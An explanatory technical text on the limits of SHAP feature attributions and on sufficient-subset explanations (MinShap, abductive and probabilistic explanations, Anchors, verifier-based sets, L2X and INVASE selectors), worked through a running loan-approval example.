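The SHAP software's waterfall plot displays a single prediction, with ten rows by default in the current version (0.52.0, dated 28 May 2026 in SHAP's *Release notes*, 2026). If the model has more features, SHAP combines those with the smallest attributions in the bottom row. In the census example in SHAP's *waterfall plot* guide, that row covers three features. The total remains correct, but large effects in opposite directions can cancel within the row.

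The bar plot also shows ten features by default, ranked by the absolute size of their attributions. For a whole dataset, it averages these absolute sizes. A similar plot in the R package shapviz used to have an extra bar for all the remaining features. ModelOriented, which publishes the package, has removed that bar, so readers can no longer see how much the plot omits.

KernelSHAP, SHAP's general-purpose method, can drop features even before plotting. It estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for many sets of features. Since version 0.47.0, it has selected ten features first by default. All other features get an attribution of exactly zero, so a zero may mean only that the feature was not selected.

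This limit also changes the attributions that remain, because they must still add up to the output minus the average. Suppose the limit were three and KernelSHAP selected income, low debt and credit history. It would divide the omitted features' total attribution equally among these three. Applicant 1's attributions would become 2.33, 1.33 and 1.33 instead of 2, 1 and 1. Applicant 2's would become 1.67, −1.33 and 0.67, so low debt would appear twice as important as credit history, although the model gives both the same weight.

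A user can avoid this by raising the limit to the total number of features, but the estimates may then be noisier. By default, KernelSHAP evaluates 2,048 sets of features plus two for every feature. For a model with 2,500 features, that is 7,048 of the 2^2500 possible sets.

### Copies share the credit

Suppose a lender records income twice, as salary and as bank deposits, and the two always agree. For one applicant, income as a whole has an attribution of 3 and low debt has 2. If the model splits income's 3 points equally between the two records, each gets 1.5. Low debt then ranks first, and a one-feature explanation omits income.

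The same split can occur when the model uses only the salary record, if the fill-in rule credits correlated features, as it did with BMI in the mortality model. Each record can be inferred from the other, so whichever comes first in an order gets all 3 points. Each comes first half the time, so each averages 1.5 points.

The ranking is also a poor guide to the best short surrogate here. If half of applicants have each feature, and income and debt are independent, attributions of 3 for income and 2 for low debt correspond to weights of 6 and 4. A surrogate that uses only one income record captures 69% of the variance in the score, while a surrogate that uses only low debt captures 31%.

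SHAP can group redundant features in its bar plot, which it finds by training small models to predict the outcome from pairs of features. In the census example in SHAP's *bar plot* guide, only marital status and relationship (the person's role in the household) are more than 50% redundant. Grouping helps a reader notice when credit is divided between redundant features. But the test measures whether a model could use either feature with the same accuracy, so it does not show which one the explained model uses.

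### Combinations become separate features

A Shapley value also divides the effect of a combination among its members. For example, a model might multiply three independent features, each with an average of zero. Whenever one of them is unknown, the average output is zero, so the last feature to become known gets all the credit. Each feature is last in a third of the possible orders, so it gets a third of the output. If the output is 10, each attribution is 3.33, whether the feature values are 10, 1 and 1 or 100, 0.1 and 1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes this equal division regardless of the features' values as a limitation of Shapley values for models that are not sums.

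The loss is clearer with the altered lender from the discussion of linear surrogates, which gives 4 points to applicants who have exactly one of a stable job and savings. The best linear surrogate gave both features a weight of zero. Shapley values do better, giving an applicant with a stable job and no savings +1 for each feature, which correctly accounts for 2 points above the average. But losing the job or gaining savings would lower this applicant's score by 4 points, as much as losing income would, even though income's attribution is +2. The list also shows having no savings as an advantage, but not that this is true only because the applicant has a stable job.

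Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question whether importance should add up when features interact, and ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. For the loan score, the value is clearly a number of points, but for a complicated model it is an average over very many situations, most of which have little to do with the case being explained.

### A ranking does not choose the best set

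Finding the best k features requires comparing sets of k features, whereas a Shapley value averages one feature's contribution over sets of every size. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes methods that return a best subset from methods that give each feature a share of the credit. Subset methods have some properties similar to those of credit-sharing methods, such as never needing to include a feature that contributes nothing, but these properties do not single out one correct subset method.

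Ranking features by the absolute size of their contributions to the score can fail to separate those that help guarantee a prediction from those that don't. For Applicant 2, income ranks first, and low debt and credit history tie for second. If we know only that the applicant has income, the approval holds 81% of the time. Also knowing that the applicant doesn't have low debt reduces this to 62.5%, while knowing their credit history instead raises it to 100%.

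Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use small artificial examples to argue that the axioms that make Shapley values attractive as a way to divide credit fairly can work against feature selection. In one example, taking the three highest-ranked features gives the wrong set.

*Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo, 2021) seemed to show the same weakness in practice in an early experiment. They generated data in which three of six features determined the target, apart from noise, and the other three were unrelated to it. They then trained XGBoost on up to 5,000 cases and calculated each feature's share of the total SHAP importance. Even with 5,000 cases, the three unrelated features together received 20%, and 32% when the data were noisier. XGBoost's own importance measure gave them 3% and 10%, respectively.

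Dunn and colleagues concluded that XGBoost, with or without SHAP, was ineffective for selecting features. They worked at Interpretable AI, which makes Optimal Trees, the method that did best in their tests. The result is also weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because a model trained on noisy data can learn to use unrelated features, and SHAP then correctly assigns them importance. In addition, the "true" importances in the experiment are shares of variance, which depend on squared effects, whereas SHAP importance depends on absolute effects, so the two can differ even when both are correct. In the loan model, for example, income accounts for 62% of the variance in the score but only 40% of the SHAP importance.

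Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested feature rankings on artificial data with six relevant features. They took the top six features by average absolute SHAP value, by Shapley effects and by SAGE. All three measures use Shapley's formula, but Shapley effects concern the model's output across the dataset, and SAGE concerns its performance. When the smaller class had 100 cases per feature, the top six were almost never the right six under any measure. With 200 cases per feature, Shapley effects and SAGE usually found the right set, but SHAP rarely did. All three methods reached an average ROC-AUC of 1.0, so a wrong list could not be detected from predictive performance. The tests with XGBoost used only two datasets and also judged the lists against the data rather than the model.

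### Replacing the average with the minimum

Averaging gives credit to redundant features because they contribute when their substitutes are missing. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) illustrates this with a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3 and X3 influences the outcome Y, with the same amount of noise added at each step. Once X3 is known, the other two features add nothing to a prediction of Y. The table shows how much variance each feature explains when it becomes known, depending on the order in which the features become known.

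| Order | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.33** | **0.83** | **1.83** |
| **Minimum (MinShap)** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

MinShap replaces the average with the minimum, which leaves only X3. Zheng and Raskutti prove that the minimum is zero exactly when a feature is redundant given all the others, as long as the data satisfy a condition they call null monotonicity. Under this condition, a feature that adds nothing to some set of features also adds nothing to any larger set.

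The condition can fail when one feature corrects another. A bathroom scale measures a person's weight plus the weight of their clothes. Clothing weight alone does not help predict diabetes, but it makes the scale reading more informative. The minimum contribution of clothing weight is zero, so MinShap would drop it. Zheng and Raskutti derive the condition from assumptions about a causal graph of the features and the outcome. An unmeasured cause, such as the person's true weight, can make the condition fail.

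Exact copies cause a different problem, because MinShap selects neither. In the town where high income and low debt always coincide, each adds nothing once the other is known, so MinShap scores both zero. Zheng and Raskutti's assumptions exclude such cases. In its main use, MinShap also measures how well features predict the label. Its result is close to the minimal-optimal set discussed earlier, and a model can still rely on features outside that set.

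### When a zero attribution hides a feature

Scientists often rank features by their average absolute SHAP value and then study only the top ones. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, cite a study of physiological age that selected 20 of 48 variables this way and a study of wastewater treatment that selected 4 of 32. They ask whether a feature with a very small average can safely be ignored, meaning that the model's output on the data never changes when only that feature changes.

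A feature can affect the model's output on real cases even if its SHAP value is exactly zero for every case in the data. When SHAP fills in left-out features with random draws, it runs the model on combinations of values that never occur together. The model's behaviour on those combinations can cancel the feature's effect on real cases in the SHAP calculation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example with two-dimensional data that lie on a ring. The model's output varies with feature 1 around the ring, yet feature 1 has a SHAP value of zero at every point on it.

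They found the example with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. They divided the plane into a grid, with one model output per cell. SHAP values are linear in these outputs, so the program could include the constraint that feature 1's SHAP value is zero in every cell on the ring. Under this constraint, it maximised the difference in output between two points with the same value of feature 2.

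This table shows the model's outputs on a grid of nine cells, which is small enough to check by hand. Real cases occur only in the four bold cells, equally often in each.

| | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 | x2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x1 = 1** | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| **x1 = 2** | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| **x1 = 3** | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

When x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the output is 1, while the average output on real cases is 0. If x1 becomes known first, the fill-in rule draws x2 from the data, where 2 is twice as common as 1 or 3. The average output is then ¼(−3) + ½(1) + ¼(−3) = −1, a change of −1. If x2 becomes known first, the average stays at 0, and adding x1 raises it to 1, a change of +1. The two changes cancel, so x1 has a SHAP value of zero. The same is true in the other three bold cells.

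All the credit therefore goes to x2. But on the real cases, the output is always 2 − x1, so x2 is unnecessary. Reporting only the highest-ranked feature would leave out x1, the only feature needed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by looking beyond the real cases to the extended support, which is every combination of the values that the features take individually. In this example, that is all nine cells. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model's output there never depends on the feature.

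The proof splits the SHAP value into two averages, one over sets that include the feature and one over sets that do not. The second average cannot depend on the feature. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, the two averages are equal, so the first cannot depend on the feature either. The difficult step is showing that this is possible only if the model ignores the feature.

In practice, values are rarely exactly zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values and averaging their absolute sizes. The shuffled rows are samples from the extended support. In the nine-cell example, this raises x1's average from 0 to 0.5.

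For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that if the feature's average absolute SHAP value on this extended distribution is at most ε, then some function g that does not use the feature satisfies

average of (f(x) − g(x))² < d²ε

A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even when its estimates of the Shapley values are poor. The proof relies on KernelSHAP being linear in the model's outputs. By default, the software now selects ten features first, which breaks this linearity, so the proof applies only with that limit switched off.

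The guarantee is weak when there are many features. A constant output of 0.5 has an average squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(4d²). This threshold is 0.01 for five features and 0.00000004 for 2,500. The theorem covers the removal of a single feature, and errors can accumulate when someone removes hundreds.

The error in the theorem is an average over shuffled rows, so g could still be inaccurate on real cases if they make up a small part of the possible combinations. The theorem also doesn't imply that a feature with a large value is needed for real cases. In the nine-cell example, shuffling gives x2 a nonzero value, although x2 is unnecessary on the real data.

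Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their examples deliberately and do not estimate how often trained models behave this way. They don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, since better methods exist. Their contribution makes a common practice safer, and shuffling the columns takes only a few lines of code.

### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a more basic objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, even when every combination of values is possible and the Shapley values are exact. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient subset that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

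Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features and four equally common inputs:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 1, the classifier outputs 1. Keeping x1 at 1 guarantees this output, so x2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75. Fixing x1 first raises the average to 1, a change of +0.25. Fixing x2 first raises it to 1.25, and then fixing x1 lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. The Shapley value of x1 is therefore zero and that of x2 is 0.25, so a one-feature list would name only x2, the irrelevant feature.

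The example predicts a number, but the problem also affects classifiers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for any number of yes/no features from four up, some classifiers give an irrelevant feature the largest absolute Shapley value on some inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva also found in their experiments that the SHAP software's ranking almost never matched the ranking by exact Shapley values. This is a separate problem, because the software may misrank features even when the exact values would be informative.

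One reply to the critics is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that someone would then need to explain what Shapley values mean and why they would not mislead people. It cites supporters' earlier claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

This dispute is largely about what "influence" means. In the two-feature example, x2 has no influence when x1 is 1, but it changes the output from −0.5 to 1.5 when x1 is 0. Shapley's axiom requires a value of zero only for a feature that never changes the average output, whatever else is known. The value of 0.25 for x2 is therefore correct as a share of the difference from the average, but it is a bad answer for someone who asks why the output was 1 and expects the listed feature to be the reason.

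In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argue that the fault is in the value function v, not in Shapley's formula, and propose changing v instead. One option is to replace the model's output with 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. In the two-feature example, x1 then gets an attribution of 0.5 and x2 gets zero. A stricter option, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts, gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding an irrelevant feature to a set never changes whether the set guarantees the prediction, so the feature's attribution is always zero.

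Applicant 2's approval shows how much the choice matters. Income and credit history form the only sufficient subset from which no feature can be removed.

| Feature | Applicant 2 | Share of the score | Share of "still approved" | Share of guaranteeing approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | yes | +2 | +0.42 | 0.5 |
| Low debt | no | −1 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Credit history | yes | +1 | +0.28 | 0.5 |
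| Stable job | no | −0.5 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Savings | no | −0.5 | −0.03 | 0 |

The last column gives the right two-feature explanation of why the model approved the loan. It doesn't show that the other three features counted against the applicant, which someone approved with no points to spare might want to know. In that column, a set that preserves the approval 99% of the time also scores no higher than an empty set.

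The stricter option can take a lot of computation, because the evaluator has to check whether sets of features guarantee the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues identify some types of classifier for which this is manageable. They also propose a small change to the SHAP software that fixes some of the known failures and barely slows it down.

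## Small sets of features that suffice for the prediction

The guarantee that Létoffé and colleagues build into their attributions can also serve as an explanation by itself. Instead of a number for every feature, the reader gets a set of features that suffices for the prediction, and often has more than one such set to choose from.

### One approval, four explanations

An abductive explanation is a sufficient subset with nothing to spare: it guarantees the prediction, and would stop doing so if it lost any one feature. In symbols, a set S is sufficient for the input x if

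f(z) = f(x) for every input z with z_S = x_S

Many papers use the term "sufficient reason". Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, apply it to any sufficient subset of features, but note that the original definition also required that no feature could be removed without making the subset insufficient.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the standard search, which deletes features one at a time:

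1. Start with all the features, which always suffice.
2. Take the next feature and check whether the others in the set still guarantee the prediction without it.
3. If they do, drop the feature for good. If not, keep it.
4. Stop after trying every feature once.

Each feature has to be tested only once, because if the guarantee fails when that feature is not fixed but many others are, it also fails when fewer of those others are fixed.

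Applicant 1 has all five features and 10 points. For the loan model, the check in step 2 amounts to setting every dropped feature to "no" and testing whether the remaining points still reach 6. Suppose the search tries dropping savings first, then the stable job, credit history, low debt and income. The total falls to 9, then 8, then 6, and the search ends with low debt and income. If it tries dropping income first, the other four features still total 6 points, so it drops income and must keep the other four.

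There are 120 possible orders, and they lead to four different sets:

| Minimal set | Points | Orders that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| income, low debt | 4 + 2 | 40 |
| income, credit history | 4 + 2 | 40 |
| income, stable job, savings | 4 + 1 + 1 | 16 |
| low debt, credit history, stable job, savings | 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 24 |

No feature appears in all four explanations, so each one omits a feature that another, equally valid one includes. The last omits income, which has the largest weight in the model. The approval did not need income, but a reader could easily conclude from that explanation that the model ignores income, which is false.

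A feature belongs to every minimal set exactly when changing it alone could change the prediction, because the other features then cannot guarantee the prediction. No single change can reverse Applicant 1's approval, so no feature belongs to all of that applicant's minimal sets. Applicant 2 has no points to spare and would be denied the loan if they lost the points for either income or credit history, so those two features form the only minimal set.

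Huang and Marques-Silva relate these sets to contrastive explanations, which are minimal groups of features that could change the prediction if their values were allowed to vary. Applicant 1 has six such groups. Four pair income with one of the other features, and two combine low debt and credit history with either a stable job or savings. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, someone could reverse the decision without changing the features that supposedly guarantee it.

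Listing every feature that appears in at least one minimal set avoids the arbitrary choice, but for Applicant 1 that means listing all five. Counting how many sets each feature appears in doesn't help much either. Income is in three of the four sets and each of the other features is in two, so low debt ties with savings although it is worth twice as many points. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) argues more generally that so many features can be relevant in this sense that relevance may be too weak a criterion for ranking them. It also proves that counting the sets that contain a given feature is intractable even for decision trees, under standard assumptions. The number of sets can be very large. If a model approves anyone with at least ten of twenty features, an applicant with all twenty has 184,756 minimal sets.

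### Allowing some error

An exact guarantee has to cover every combination of the other features, however rare, so the sets can be very large. Subercaseaux and colleagues give an example with 1,000 yes/no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the model predicts yes when the weights of the features present add up to at least 1,250. For an input with all 1,000 features, every minimal set contains the first feature and 250 of the others. But if the others are random, each with a 50% chance of being present, the first feature alone preserves the prediction with a probability above 0.999999.

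A probabilistic explanation therefore requires only that

P(f(z) = f(x) given z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

The sufficiency error is then at most 1 − δ. For yes/no features, setting δ to 1 gives the exact version. In the example, allowing a tiny error shrinks the explanation from 251 features to one.

A search for a small set of features can either limit the number of features and minimise the error, or limit the error and minimise the number of features. For Applicant 1, the best single feature is income, with an error of 19%. Allowing an error of up to 20% gives the same answer, but allowing only 5% requires two features, which happen to leave no error.

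Fixing the number of features suits a reader who can absorb only a limited amount of information, while fixing the error suits a lender who has to vouch for the stated probability. With the error fixed, however, the number of features needed is hard to predict. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, even for linear models, requiring a slightly higher probability can greatly increase it.

The stated probability also depends on the fill-in rule. If each of the 999 minor features were present in only a fifth of inputs, they would provide about 200 points on average instead of 500. The first feature alone would then preserve the prediction in fewer than 1 in 1,000 draws.

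The probability that fixing a set of features preserves the prediction can be calculated for one input or averaged over all inputs, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines both versions. In the loan model, holding income fixed preserves the decision 81% of the time for Applicant 1 and 79% of the time on average over all applicants.

Deletion becomes less reliable once some error is allowed. Suppose a model has two independent features, each with three equally common values, and approves everyone except people for whom exactly one feature is "high". An applicant with two "high" values is approved. Knowing both values guarantees the approval, knowing only one preserves it with probability 1/3, and knowing neither preserves it with probability 5/9. If the required probability is 1/2, removing either feature alone breaks the requirement, so deletion returns both features even though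 the empty set is sufficient.

### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how difficult these questions are for three kinds of model with yes/no features in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Decision diagrams generalise decision trees.

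| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set guarantee the prediction? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Does some set of at most k features guarantee it? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other features lead to a "yes"? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no known fast algorithm. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, because no fast algorithm for them is known even with an instant solver for NP-complete problems. For a neural network, checking whether one set of features suffices is already hard, and there are exponentially many sets to check. #P-complete problems involve counting, and most theorists think they are harder than the other three kinds.

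The problem in the second row is easy for linear models because the search can take features in order of how much they help. For a decision tree, the features on an input's path always suffice, but finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard. Being able to read a tree therefore doesn't guarantee that a computer can quickly find a short explanation of its prediction.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied the version that allows error. They separate the difficulty of choosing among all the possible sets from that of calculating the probability for each set. Sampling largely removes the difficulty of calculating the probability, because about 26,500 random draws are enough to estimate it to within a percentage point with 99% confidence, however many features there are. Choosing a set remains hard. Unless P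 = NP, no fast algorithm for general classifiers can guarantee a set reasonably close to the smallest size, so in the worst case a fast algorithm may return almost all the features when a few would do.

Kozachinskiy (2023) proved the same for decision trees in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*. Subercaseaux and colleagues state a version of this result that holds unless SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial.

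Allowing error can make the search harder. For a decision tree, deleting features one at a time quickly finds a minimal set that guarantees the prediction, meaning that no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that when the set only has to preserve the prediction with a given probability below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a minimal set unless P = NP.

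These results concern the worst case and rest on unproven assumptions, so they don't rule out programs that work well on ordinary data. But they make an explanation that names 40 features ambiguous, since the prediction may require all 40 or the program may have missed a set of five that suffices.

### A fast method for linear models

Subercaseaux and colleagues also prove a positive result. For a linear model whose yes/no features are independent and equally likely to be either, a fast algorithm can find the smallest set for a probability very close to the one requested. It gives every feature a score:

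score = weight × (+1 for "yes", −1 for "no") × (+1 if the model said yes, −1 if it said no)

The algorithm then takes features from the highest score down. For Applicant 2, income scores 4, credit history 2, a stable job and savings −1 each, and low debt −2, so income comes first and credit history second. Credit history and low debt would tie if features were ranked by absolute score, but the signed scores put low debt last.

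The algorithm estimates each probability by sampling, which fails if the true probability is very close to the requested one. It therefore shifts the requested probability by a small random amount, which makes such closeness unlikely.

The method is fast in theory but not yet very practical. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that 500 features already require a lot of computation if the target is allowed to move by 0.1 and the algorithm is allowed to fail 1% of the time. By their formula, each of about nine steps needs more than 100 million samples with these settings. The ordering argument also fails when some features are more common than others.

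### Anchors

*Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced Anchors, a sampling-based method that works with any classifier. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income: yes and low debt: yes", and other inputs that satisfy it nearly always get the same prediction. Its precision is one minus the sufficiency error, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it.

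The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the most promising candidates at each step. It uses most of its samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart. It looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that appear to reach the required precision, typically 95%.

| Rule for Applicant 1 | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| income | 81% | 50% |
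| income, low debt | 100% | 25% |
| income, stable job, savings | 100% | 12.5% |
| low debt, credit history, stable job, savings | 100% | 6.25% |

With a 95% precision requirement, Anchors should return a rule that combines income with either low debt or credit history. Shorter rules cover more applicants here because every condition excludes half of them. With real data, a rule with one rare condition can cover fewer people than a rule with three common ones.

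Bassan and colleagues checked how often the sets found by Anchors give an exact guarantee. They used neural networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), with 100 images from each. The sets were sufficient for 25%, 3% and 17% of the images, respectively. Those found by SIS, another method without formal guarantees, were sufficient for 22%, 0% and 6%. An anchor is therefore not a guarantee, although Anchors may still have met its own target, because a rule with 95% precision can fail one time in twenty.

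### Measured sizes and running times

Researchers get an exact guarantee for a neural network by using a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to the input alters the prediction. They usually permit only small changes, within a fixed distance of the original input. This makes the proof easier and the sets smaller, but it weakens the guarantee. If the loan model's features can only be 0 or 1 and the permitted distance is 0.1, no feature can change, so the empty set counts as sufficient for every applicant.

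Bassan and colleagues speed up deletion by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that is certain to contain the original network's output, so a set that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original. If the check fails, the program searches for an input that changes the original network's prediction. If it finds none, it splits some merged neurons and tries again.

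| Images | Average time, ordinary deletion | Average time, merged neurons | Average time, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 0.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1.2 s |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 0.1 s |

The explanations are still large. With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the faster method returned an average of 204 of the 784 pixels, and ordinary deletion returned 409. Both methods would return the same set given enough time, so the difference reflects how far each had got when the time ran out.

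Much smaller sets are possible when the model has a simpler structure. In a neural additive model, a separate small network turns each feature into points, and the model adds them up, much as the loan model does. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) first calculate how far each feature could push the total towards the other class. They rank the features by this amount and use the verifier to find how many of the top-ranked ones they have to keep. For additive models this gives the smallest possible set, because swapping a feature for a higher-ranked one never breaks the guarantee.

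| Dataset | Smallest set | Deletion, plain order | Deletion, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On the Breast Cancer dataset, three quarters of the features that ordinary deletion kept were there only because of the order in which it tried them. The new method was the slowest of the three on HELOC, but the paper doesn't mention this exception when it describes the method's gains in running time.

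Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced test values per check. This took 5 to 7 seconds and gave even smaller sets, averaging 2.7 features on Credit and 3.0 on HELOC. But only 31% and 25% of these sets passed the verifier's check. The rest were too small because the samples had missed narrow peaks and dips in the model's output.

Additive models cannot represent combinations of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that the search becomes as hard as for general neural networks even if each part of the model combines only a small, fixed number of features. The search becomes manageable again if the features fall into small groups with no interactions between groups. The table shows results for models of this kind, with sizes as a percentage of all features.

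| Dataset | Smallest set | Deletion, plain order | Deletion, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 31%, 216 s | 66%, 3,064 s | 55%, 1,620 s |
| HELOC | 21%, 710 s | 55%, 2,991 s | 62%, 3,216 s |
| COMPAS | 20%, 40 s | 32%, 1,334 s | 24%, 168 s |
| California Housing | 16%, 50 s | 17%, 10 s | 16%, 10 s |

Ordering by sensitivity helped on German Credit but hurt on HELOC, so it does not reliably give a short set. Several of the paper's average times for deletion are within seconds of one hour, which suggests a time limit. If there was one, some of the deletion sets might have become smaller with more time.

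For models whose parts overlap more, Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a feature can take different values in different parts of the model at once. The test covers every real input as well as impossible ones, so a set that passes is certainly sufficient, but the test can also reject some sufficient sets. On COMPAS, the resulting sets averaged 51% of the features, compared with 40% when features were deleted in order of sensitivity on the same model.

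The smallest averages in these experiments can be misleading. On Breast Cancer, the sets for the models with small groups averaged 1.6% of the features. The usual version of that dataset has 30 features, so the average is about half a feature, and many of the sets must have been empty. An empty set here means that no change within the permitted distance alters the prediction, but it does not show which features led the model to its decision.

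### Selectors that choose features for every input

All the methods described so far start a new search for every prediction. A selector is a neural network that learns to choose features, so explaining a new prediction takes one quick calculation.

L2X, short for "learning to explain", is the best-known example. Jianbo Chen, Song and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in *Learning to Explain*. It aims to

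maximise I(X_S; Y), with k features in S

Y is the model's output, and I is mutual information, which measures how much the selected values reduce uncertainty about Y. The selector receives the whole input, so it can choose different features for different people.

Calculating mutual information directly is impractical for complex data. L2X therefore trains a second network, the predictor, which sees only the selected values, with the rest blanked out, and estimates the model's output. The selector and the predictor learn together to increase

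E(log q(Y | X_S))

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the model's actual output. Apart from a constant, this average is a lower bound on the information that the masked input carries about the output.

INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar introduced in 2019, replaces the fixed k with a penalty for each selected feature, so it can select two features for one person and six for another. A third network, which takes every feature as input, provides a baseline for judging how well the selection works. INVASE was designed to find the features relevant to a label, but it can be trained on a model's outputs instead.

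### When the choice of features gives away the answer

The predictor receives the values of the selected features and also which features were selected. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the selector and predictor are trained together, the selector can determine the answer from the full input and encode it in its choice of features.

Suppose that a selector for the loan model may show only one feature. It shows "stable job" for everyone the model approves and "savings" for everyone it declines. The predictor can infer the decision just from which feature is visible, so it matches the model for all 32 combinations of features. An honest explanation that always shows income matches the model for 28.

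The values themselves are almost no help in predicting the decision here. Someone who sees only whether an applicant has a stable job can do no better than guess "declined" every time, which is right for 18 of the 32 combinations. Applicant 2 was approved, and the explanation given is "stable job: no", although the lack of a stable job counted against approval.

A selector can also leave out a feature that the model uses for every prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva use a classifier with three yes/no features, x1, x2 and x3, which outputs x2 when x1 is 1 and x3 when x1 is 0. A selector limited to one feature can show x2 in the first case and x3 in the second. The predictor is then always right because it copies the visible value, but x1 never appears in an explanation. Jethani and colleagues prove that training the selector and predictor jointly can produce explanations that omit features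 like x1, which determine which part of a model applies.

The exact sets do better on this classifier. When all three features are 1, the minimal sets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}. The second set omits x1 but still guarantees the output, because x2 and x3 give the same output whichever one the classifier uses. The selector's explanation, "x2 = 1", would preserve the output only 75% of the time if x1 and x3 were random.

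### Tests and remedies

Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X. The evaluator trains a separate predictor on randomly chosen sets of features. Because the choice is random, it carries no information about the answer, and the predictor has to learn from the features' values. The evaluator then gives this predictor the features that the selector chose. The selector that shows "stable job" or "savings" drops from 32 matches to 18, while an explanation that always shows income stays at 28.

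REAL-X, from the same paper, applies this idea during training. Its predictor learns from random sets of features, so it can't learn to infer the output from which features the selector chose. The selector learns to choose features whose values make that predictor give a high probability to the right output.

This does not remove the problem completely. Suppose that a selector for the loan model may show one feature and always picks the one whose value best supports the actual decision:

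| Applicants | Combinations | Feature shown | Probability of the actual decision, given that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, with income | 13 | income: yes | 81% |
| Approved, without income | 1 | low debt: yes | 56% |
| Declined, without income | 15 | income: no | 94% |
| Declined, with income | 3 | low debt: no | 69% |

The most likely decision is correct in every row, so EVAL-X gives this selector 32 matches out of 32. No single feature provides that much information. The selector had to use the other features to choose which one to show, and an applicant who reads "low debt: no" cannot tell that she has income, or that the selector left income out because having it favoured approval. These explanations are still far more sensible than the ones based on a code, because each value shown supports the decision.

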